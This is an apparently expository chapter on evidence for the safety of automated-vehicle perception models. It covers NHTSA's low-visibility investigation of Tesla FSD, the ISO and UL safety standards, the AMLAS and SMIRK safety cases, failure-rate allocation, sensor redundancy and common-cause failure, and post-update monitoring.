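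A manufacturer whose safety argument relies on such a detector needs separate evidence that the detector works. Good results for the perception model in clear weather do not provide that evidence, because the detector matters most when the model is failing. Under the zero-failure bound, the manufacturer needs 300 independent degraded episodes without a missed alarm to show that the detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of such episodes.

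Testers also need ground truth for whether perception is degraded. Perception can be defined as degraded when the model no longer detects a pedestrian or vehicle early enough for the car to stop. This works better than a definition based on weather, because light fog may make no difference at 20 km/h but be dangerous at 100 km/h. Applying this definition requires labelled recordings or track tests in fog, glare and dust, and an update to the perception model can change the result.

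### The US investigation of Tesla

The most detailed public record of a dispute over degradation detection concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million cars (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). Four cars had crashed after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged, and one of them had killed a pedestrian.

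Tesla introduced a degradation detector in mid-2021, when it began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024. It began developing an update to the detector the next day, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026.

By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In those it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency had first asked how FSD reacts to reduced visibility in general, but its description of the problem now focused on whether the detector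 recognises degradation and warns the driver. That is the right emphasis for a Level 2 system, because drivers can compensate for poor perception only if they notice it in time.

Tesla estimated that its update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. The estimate does not imply that the update would have prevented those three crashes or helped in the other six. It also comes from Tesla's own analysis of crashes the company already knew about. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

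The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. Nobody has published how far FSD drove in fog, glare or dust, so the nine crashes show how the detector can fail but cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

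On the same day, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million cars and both the original and the updated detector. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, an upgrade means the agency has found enough information to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant. Electrek (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall, so the upgrade does not mean that the agency has found FSD defective.

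### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests, is also a useful list of the evidence a degradation detector needs. For each kind of reduced visibility, the agency asks how long FSD takes to recognise the condition after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. The agency also asks for the greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

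In its letter, NHTSA asks for the alarm thresholds and the counts of correct, false and missed alarms for two versions of the detector, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training and test data. The letter covers conditions that the car cannot clear on its own, and NHTSA notes that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. The results may therefore provide little information about cases such as a pedestrian at dusk in light rain.

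In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has also asked for the reasons and any tests of how the change affected drivers. A less intrusive alert is sensible if most alarms are false, but a driver looking elsewhere may not notice it, which can leave less time to respond.

NHTSA also asks how Tesla has reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes led to more missed detections. Unnecessary braking is a hazard, though not always a large one. On the day of the letter, the agency closed a 2022 investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

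In the letter, NHTSA also quotes public claims about FSD, including Elon Musk's statement that it "can operate in all conditions" and a company post that it can drive in a whiteout, and asks whether they are accurate. NHTSA (2025) had already raised concerns about messages implying that FSD could operate safely without continuous monitoring. A driver who believes such claims has less reason to watch the road and will need more warning time from the detector.

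On 6 August, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer the request about false detections, because the company needed more time to compile supporting documents. By November 2026 the agency had not announced a recall or a defect finding, and the case was still open.

A later crash adds little evidence on this question. On 13 October a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, or established that poor visibility played a part.

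Outsiders can check very little of Tesla's account. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), for example, concerns data on eight of the incidents. Some of the withheld information may be legitimately commercial, but without it nobody outside the company and the agency can assess the estimate of three crashes in nine.

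### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Musk defended Tesla's reliance on cameras alone by saying that its vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. If radar often produces false detections of obstacles, combining it with a good camera model can make the result worse. Musk also argued that cameras and artificial neural networks make sense because humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks.

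The first part is plausible for ordinary driving in clear weather, where radar adds little and its false detections can cause unnecessary braking. It is weaker in fog, which degrades the camera signal but barely affects radar. The comparison with humans suggests that cameras can be enough for a driver who slows down when visibility is poor. It does not show that FSD recognises when to slow down, and NHTSA is investigating whether it does.

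Tesla said in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminated the degradation that glare causes. Using the sensor's raw signal could preserve detail that image processing would discard, but it cannot recover detail from saturated pixels or restore light that fog has scattered on its way to the camera. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have the update.

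Critics want a second kind of sensor, and Jalopnik argues that glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar or lidar. This is largely right for radar but overstates how well lidar works in fog, which its pulses have to cross twice. Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı* reports that Musk named small, dark animals on grey asphalt at night as a difficulty for Tesla's cars. Lidar would help there, although dark fur, like a dark coat, reflects its pulses weakly. The same article says that Waymo combines 13 cameras with four lidars and six radars.

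NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public. The title seems to support the critics, but Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* reasonably warns that the phrase could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case. The article adds that radar also produces errors and needs careful fusion with other sensors.

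The critics have the stronger argument about detecting degraded perception. A vehicle hidden from a camera by glare usually still returns a clear radar echo, so radar could have shown that something was wrong in the crashes where FSD lost or never detected the vehicle ahead. Radar would not necessarily have prevented those crashes, because driver-assistance software often discards echoes from stationary objects, which include bridges and signs. The validation results NHTSA requested from before and after the change to cameras alone could provide better evidence than either side has published.

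### When nobody can take over

At Level 2, the detector is adequate if it warns an attentive driver early enough. Without a driver, the car has to respond to the warning itself. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla began unsupervised robotaxi rides in Austin in January 2026 with the same FSD software that NHTSA was investigating for traffic violations. In September it began commercial service with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an inquiry into how Tesla certified the car under federal safety standards, but it does not specifically address perception in poor visibility.

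A driverless car whose perception is degraded can slow down, stop in its lane or pull over, but each option requires some perception. If fog limits reliable pedestrian detection to 15 metres, the car can stop in time from at most about 33 km/h, assuming a half-second delay and a deceleration of 4 m/s². To choose that speed, the car needs an estimate of its current detection distance, so an alarm that only signals degraded perception is not enough.

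If mud suddenly blinds the sensors of a car travelling at 50 km/h and the car brakes gently, at 3 m/s², it takes 4.6 seconds and 32 metres to stop, relying only on what it detected before the mud hit. A pedestrian can walk more than six metres in that time, enough to cross the lane. Braking harder shortens this distance but increases the risk that a vehicle behind will hit the car, especially in fog. Pulling over avoids leaving the car in a traffic lane, but the car then has to detect cyclists, kerbs and people beside the road. The Cruise car in San Francisco dragged the pedestrian while trying to pull over.

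Developers therefore have to test the safe stop in traffic, with the same blocked lenses, fog and glare that trigger it. They also have to test false alarms because, as Ünal and colleagues point out, an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic is itself a hazard.

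## Building a safety case for a perception model

The developer of the city taxi now has dataset scores, coverage figures, results from simulated and staged crossings, a road record and tests of a degradation detector. Each supports a narrow claim, such as "the model missed none of these 3,000 pedestrians". People who cross in front of the taxi depend on a much broader claim, that the taxi is acceptably safe around pedestrians throughout its ODD. A safety case connects the evidence to the broad claim by breaking that claim into smaller ones, giving evidence for the smallest, and explaining why the smaller claims, together with some stated assumptions, are enough to establish the larger ones.

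Engineers often draw the safety argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, assumptions and evidence. The diagram makes missing evidence easy to find, but the argument may still be unsound, because a line between two claims shows only that the developer believes one supports the other.

### Four standards and their status

| Document | Dangers covered | Contribution to the safety case | Status |
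|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults, such as a broken circuit or a programming error | Risk levels, and development methods for each level | Standard; second edition 2018 |
| ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) | Insufficient performance without a fault; foreseeable misuse | A search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour; criteria for the remaining risk | Standard, 2022 |
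| ISO/PAS 8800 | Both kinds of danger, where they arise in AI components | Requirements, data and evidence for the AI part of the argument | Publicly available specification, December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Anything that could make a vehicle without a human supervisor unsafe | Topics the safety case has to address; independent assessment; indicators from use | US standard, first edition 2020 |

All four are voluntary unless a law, an authority or a contract refers to them, and following them does not give a company permission to put a car on the road. The legal duty to submit a safety case comes from rules such as UN Regulation No. 185.

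Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation occurs, and how well people can control it. The combination gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or "QM", for which ordinary quality management is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table of combinations, in which a common and potentially fatal hazard is level B if a driver can easily control it and level D if nobody can. The rating for a fault that disables a pedestrian detector can therefore rise by two levels when the developer removes the driver.

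Under ISO 26262, a higher safety integrity level calls for more rigorous development. The standard relies on this rigour to make errors rare enough and does not focus on measuring the error rate, as Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. They checked which of the standard's 83 software methods still work for machine learning, counting strongly recommended methods double. Without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods still work. With a specification but a model that people cannot interpret, 97 per cent of the testing methods still work, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods do. A pedestrian detector lacks a complete specification and is hard to interpret, so its developer can use at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods. The count predates the second edition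 of ISO 26262, but both obstacles remain.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that involve no fault in the sense of ISO 26262, such as a detector missing dark coats because its training data contained too few of them. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. For the detector ALFNet, pedestrians with hidden ankles were an unknown hazardous scenario until researchers compared the miss rates. Developers also need an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, for instance that the new system is at least as safe as the one it replaces. They then translate this criterion into test targets for each class of scenario.

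Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm warn against treating a QM rating as proof that a component is harmless. In their example, the perception system misclassifies a road as suitable for hands-off driving, and the car lets the driver release the wheel. The fault analysis gives a QM rating because the driver remains responsible, but the SOTIF analysis identifies a possible severe injury that the driver may not always prevent. The researchers constructed the example and assumed that its risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, so it shows how the classification can miss a hazard but not how often this happens.

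ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI. ISO accepts that AI applications vary too much, and change too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptable risk. The specification instead gives principles that each project must use to make its own safety argument, and it leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. UL 4600 also leaves the choice of methods open. It lists what a safety case must consider but sets no pass threshold for perception. A company that follows all four documents must still decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable.

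### One pedestrian detector, from hazard to monitoring

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins et al., 2025) describes its six stages (scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment) and illustrates the method with a stop-sign detector. Hawkins also wrote a worked example for ISO/PAS 8800, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, the British standards body. It uses almost the same detector and the same requirements, so the two publications amount to one example.

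In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a pedestrian detector, working independently of the people who invented AMLAS. The detector is part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car with a driver. Its ODD is a country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

| Step | SMIRK's pedestrian detector | The stop-sign detector |
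|---|---|---|
| System hazard | Missing a pedestrian; braking for something that is not a pedestrian | Driving past a stop sign; stopping without reason |
| Perception requirement | At most 7% missed within 50 m; position correct to 50 cm | Detection in 95% of frames within 80 m; position correct to 1.2 m |
| Data requirement | Distances from 10 to 100 m, every viewing angle, fair representation of sex and age | UK signs, images like those from the car's camera, every viable combination of conditions |
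| Verification | Simulated people who do not appear in the training data | Difficult images, some of them artificial, from people outside the development team |
| Integration | Radar, detector and brakes together in the simulator | The same tests again on the car's own computer |
| Monitoring | A second model rejects unfamiliar images | Checks during use, and a review of the hazards as conditions change |

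The BSI example ends at verification, so the last two entries for the stop-sign detector come from Paterson and colleagues.

SMIRK's requirements fit its braking distance fairly well. At 70 km/h the car needs about 41 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and a deceleration of 6 m/s². Between 50 and 41 metres from a pedestrian, the detector has time to process four frames. With a 7 per cent miss rate, it would miss the pedestrian in all four about once in 42,000 encounters if misses in successive frames were independent, but about once in 14 if it missed the same people in every frame. Borg and colleagues limit this problem with a separate requirement that, in 99 per cent of five-frame sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian at most once, but the requirement does not limit misses in the remaining 1 per cent.

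The stop-sign requirement has the same weakness. If testers pool the frames of all signs, a detector that never sees one sign in twenty can meet a 95 per cent requirement. Paterson and colleagues say the figure should follow from the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Neither they nor Hawkins gives that number, so a reader cannot check the derivation.

Borg and colleagues considered a missed pedestrian easier for a driver to control than unnecessary braking, because the driver can still brake for the pedestrian but cannot undo sudden braking. SMIRK therefore brakes only if the radar finds an object on a collision course, the camera model recognises a pedestrian, and another model finds nothing unfamiliar in the image. This reduces false alarms, but the car might not brake for a person dressed as a giant bottle, because the image could fail the familiarity check. That can be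 a reasonable choice with an attentive driver but would be dangerous in a driverless taxi, so the taxi's developer could not simply reuse SMIRK's safety case.

SMIRK's data show how a requirement can look satisfied on paper. They cover 4,928 scenarios with eight simulated figures. Borg and colleagues kept the figures in the training and verification data separate, which is good practice because the model cannot pass by recognising a figure it was trained on. As a result, however, the training data contain three adults and no child. The 1,848 verification scenarios contain just three people, including one boy, so they test the model across distances and angles much more thoroughly than across different pedestrians.

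For the stop-sign detector, Hawkins starts from about 52,000 German images of 43 kinds of sign. He divides rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage into bands, which form 1,728 combinations. One image of every sign in every combination would take more than 74,000 images, although some combinations are impossible. Artificial images, some made by generative AI, make up for the shortage of heavy-rain images. Removing signs that do not exist in Britain makes the dataset more representative of British roads, but the remaining images still show German streets. Equal image resolution also does not show that a different camera behaves like the car's own.

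The most serious gap is between the safety requirements and the score used to represent them. Hawkins combines the three requirements for the stop-sign detector into a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. A detector that finds 90 per cent of the signs with no false detections can reach that score while failing the 95 per cent requirement. To justify the threshold, he proposes showing that boxes too inaccurate for the mAP requirement also violate the distance requirement. He needs to show the reverse, that every detector that violates the distance requirement also fails the mAP requirement. Paterson and colleagues make the same mistake, but they rightly list the choice of precise metrics for safety requirements among AMLAS's open questions.

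In the verification example, the chosen model keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The aim was to show that the model detects signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. That would require converting haze level to visibility in metres and testing human drivers on the same scenes, and the example includes neither step.

A good verification result may no longer hold once the model is integrated into the car. The car's computer may store the model's weights with fewer digits than the development computer, which can change borderline detections. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat the verification on the final hardware. They also want developers to monitor the model's performance in use and revisit the original hazards. Clinical use of a prostate-cancer system revealed a hazard that the designers had not listed: the model classified the tissue correctly but marked too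 little of it.

### A short safety case and its weakest link

For the taxi, part of the argument might look like this.

| | Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At up to 50 km/h, the taxi stops for pedestrians who enter its lane at dusk in light rain, if they are at least 31 m away | Claims 2 to 5 | Whether the claims below are sufficient |
| 2 | The taxi can stop within 31 m | Braking tests on wet asphalt | Worn tyres, polished road surfaces |
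| 3 | The model misses fewer than 0.1% of these pedestrians at that distance | 3,000 independent encounters without a miss | Errors in the ground truth |
| 4 | The 3,000 encounters represent those the taxi will have | A comparison of clothing, movement, light and rain with recorded traffic | **Weakest link:** attributes that nobody recorded |
| 5 | The model in the taxi is the one in the test | Version records and repeated tests on the taxi's computer | Later changes to cameras or software |

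More tests can strengthen claims 2 and 3 directly. Claim 4 is harder to support because the developer can compare only the attributes it has thought of. If the recordings contain few people emerging from behind parked cars, another 3,000 encounters from the same streets may also contain few. The developer can search the misses for common features and let outsiders choose some of the test locations.

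Claim 1 is also stronger than claim 3 supports. A miss rate below 0.1 per cent could still mean missing almost one pedestrian in 1,000, so claim 1 needs a permitted failure rate too. That rate has to be derived from a target for the whole car.

### Dividing a target among components

Suppose the developer adopts the indicative European figure of one death in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) and assigns 40 per cent of it to perception, leaving the rest for planning, hardware faults and a reserve. Perception may then cause at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. If one pedestrian dies for every 50 that the taxi detects too late to brake, it may make at most one such late detection every 500,000 hours. The taxi meets ten pedestrians an hour, so this is one in five million encounters.

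Demonstrating the required late-detection rate across all pedestrians would take 15 million encounters, 5,000 times as many as a dataset test with 3,000 provides. But most pedestrians never enter the taxi's path. If one in 1,000 does, the developer can allow one late detection in 5,000 among those who do. Demonstrating this takes 15,000 encounters with people who step into the path, which is expensive but possible by combining track tests and validated simulation.

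The lower number depends on estimates of how many pedestrians the taxi meets, how many enter its path and how many late detections are fatal. If each estimate is too low by a factor of three, the permitted miss rate is 27 times too high. A safety case therefore has to support these estimates with evidence too.

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argues that nobody can judge a sensor's failure rate without considering the rest of the system, because other sensors may compensate and many failures don't affect safety. This is right, and it explains why a manufacturer should not have to prove that a single camera misses only one pedestrian in five million. But a manufacturer could also use the argument to excuse a poor camera by pointing to a planner or second sensor that it has tested no better.

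The requirement also has to use a quantity that matters for driving. In an example from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, perception misplaces a stopped car 150 metres ahead by 5 metres. The error is only about 3 per cent of the distance, but it can make a car on the roadside appear to be in the lane. At 108 km/h, a stopped car in the lane calls for immediate braking at 3 m/s² or more, while one on the roadside calls for none. The paper proposes measuring sideways position relative to the lanes.

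### Redundant sensors and common-cause failure

Mobileye's researchers also made the best-known argument for reaching very low failure rates with limited testing. Their target for dangerous sensing errors is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would take on the order of 10⁹ test examples to demonstrate directly. If the car has two sensing channels whose errors are independent, the probability that both fail is the product of their failure rates. Each channel then needs a failure rate of only about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which takes on the order of 10⁵ examples per channel to demonstrate. Mobileye has since promoted systems in which cameras form one channel and radar and lidar form the other.

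Take two channels that each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ per hour. If they are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁸. Now let a share β of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other. The joint probability becomes

P(both fail) = β × p + [(1 − β) × p]²

With p = 10⁻⁴ and β = 1 per cent, the total is about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the independent figure. Almost all of it comes from the first term, the probability of a common-cause failure, so making each channel ten times as reliable reduces the total only tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

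For the joint failure rate to stay close to 10⁻⁸ per hour, β, the share of one channel's failures that also affect the other, would have to be around 0.01 per cent. Under the zero-failure bound, a tester would need to observe 30,000 failures of one channel, with the other working each time, to demonstrate this. At one failure in 10,000 hours, that would take 300 million hours of ordinary driving, exactly as long as demonstrating the joint rate without the redundancy argument. Redundancy therefore reduces the test driving needed only if developers can justify independence in some other way, mainly by finding and removing shared causes of failure.

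Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify treating sensor errors as approximately independent by pointing to differences between the sensors. Bad weather impairs cameras but affects radar much less, while metal objects can mislead radar but not cameras. For camera and lidar, they accept that fog, rain and snow affect both, but argue that the camera tends to miss objects whereas the lidar tends to report false ones. The argument is good for camera and radar but less convincing for camera and lidar, because fog and rain also weaken the lidar's echoes and can make it miss a pedestrian at the same moment as the camera.

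Studies of sensors in bad weather confirm that weather is a shared cause of camera and lidar errors, but they measure each sensor's degradation separately, so they do not give β. To estimate β, testers have to count the cases that both sensors miss. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 50 of 1,000 pedestrians at dusk in the rain. If their errors were unrelated in those conditions, both sensors would miss about 2.5 of the same pedestrians. If testers find 20, something besides the weather links the errors, perhaps dark clothing, which reflects little light back to either sensor.

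Channels with different sensors can also share labelled data, a clock, a power supply, a map or a tracking program. If the same annotators overlooked people lying on the road, models trained on their labels may miss them in both camera images and lidar points. Using different development teams helps, but experiments with conventional software in the 1980s found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

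The benefit of a second channel also depends on how the two are combined. If the car brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian, their miss rates multiply, provided the misses are independent, but their false alarm rates roughly add. SMIRK brakes only when both channels agree, which has the opposite effect. With a radar that misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and a camera that misses 7 per cent, SMIRK's rule would miss about 8 per cent. A claim of redundancy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which error the second channel reduces.

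### Evidence after an update

A safety case covers one version of a car in one place. If the developer retrains the model, fits a new camera or moves the service to another city, the type of change determines which parts of the evidence remain valid.

| Evidence | Retrained model | New camera | New city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Mostly valid | Needs a check for new sensor failures | Needs a check for new road users and rules |
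| Labelled test recordings | Valid if the developer did not train or tune on them | Valid only if the images match | Valid for shared conditions; gaps need new recordings |
| Model's test scores | Invalid until repeated | Invalid until repeated | Valid only for shared conditions |
| Validation of the simulator | Sensor comparison valid; effect on the model needs a check | Camera model needs new validation | Valid if weather and materials are similar |
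| Braking tests | Valid | Valid | Valid if surfaces and slopes are similar |
| Crash record | Indirect support | Indirect support | Indirect support |

The table shows why a safety case should record assumptions next to each piece of evidence. If the claim about detection names the camera model and software version, the developer can find every result that a new camera affects. ISO/PAS 8800 accordingly covers periodically re-evaluating the argument, as well as retraining the model and renewing its validation and approval.

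After retraining a model, developers run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the change made anything worse. A lower total number of misses can hide new failures. Suppose the old model missed 12 of 3,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 8. The new model detects nine of the pedestrians the old one missed, but misses five that the old one detected. If four of those five are carrying umbrellas, the update may be more dangerous in the rain despite its better score. A useful release rule therefore limits new misses within each important group as well as the overall miss rate. Repeated use also makes the test set weaker evidence, so some of the recordings have to be new.

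Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose validating the sensing system on recordings after every major update, because repeating road tests each time would be impractical. They collect the recordings from human drivers and assume that the automated car's own driving would change the sensor data only slightly. That assumption is plausible for ordinary traffic but less so just before a collision, when late braking changes what the sensors record.

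After regression tests, a developer can release the update in stages: first silently, then in a few cars, then in the whole fleet. If 50 taxis drive ten hours a day for two weeks without a dangerous perception failure, their 7,000 hours rule out failure rates above about one in 2,300 hours. A staged release can catch a badly broken update early and limit the number of people it endangers, but it cannot confirm the target in the allocation example, which was one failure in 500,000 hours. The developer still depends on the rest of the argument to support that target.

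### Objections to safety cases, and the replies

The people who write a safety case usually want the product to pass, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Critics including Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, have warned of this confirmation bias. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The official review found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined its safety case.

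Independent assessment is the usual remedy, and UL 4600 calls for it. The assessor needs access to the data and enough time, which can be hard to provide even for small systems. AMLAS prescribes 34 separate documents and results, and Borg and colleagues found that SMIRK's safety case became large even though its ODD contains only one road, one pedestrian and sunny weather. Everyone in their two formal inspections came from an organisation that had co-written the paper. But Borg and colleagues also published the software, the data and the whole argument, which few manufacturers do, so outsiders can look for mistakes.

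Reviewers can also require the developer to list what would make each claim false, look for that counter-evidence and record the result. To test the claim that the 3,000 encounters are representative, the developer could ask a separate team to find pedestrians the model misses. Finding no counter-evidence is stronger support for the claim if the team had a budget and a reward for success, because it is then more likely to have searched hard.

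Safety cases are also criticised because their trees of claims rarely state how sure anyone is of each step. If an argument depends on ten independent steps and an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, the assessor should be only about 60 per cent sure that all ten hold. Assigning a probability to every step would show how doubt accumulates, but many of the probabilities would be guesses, and multiplying them would give a result that looks more precise than it is. It is more useful to identify the few steps on which the conclusion depends most, and to use probabilities where data support them.

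Critics also object that companies can document good processes instead of good performance. This objection has some force against ISO 26262. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the standard's central principle is that rigorous development makes the remaining risk acceptable, but a team can follow every procedure and still train a detector that misses children. AMLAS partly answers the objection by calling for measurable performance and robustness requirements, although the mAP threshold for stop signs shows that a metric can measure the wrong thing.

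The most practical reply is to attach a safety performance indicator to each important claim. The indicator is a measurement from actual use, with a limit that, if exceeded, would show the claim to be false. Suppose the taxi's safety case claims a miss rate below 0.1 per cent at dusk in light rain. In 5,000 encounters under those conditions, the fleet should record at most about five misses. If it records 12, the claim is very probably false, because a model with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 per cent would produce 12 or more in only about one in 200 samples of that size. The developer should decide beforehand how to respond, for example by keeping the taxis off the road at dusk in the rain until it has found the cause.

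An indicator works only if developers can find what the fleet failed to detect. Tracing pedestrians back through earlier frames does not reveal those whom no sensor ever captures clearly, so developers also need an independent source of detections, such as roadside cameras at a few crossings or people who review random stretches of raw recordings.
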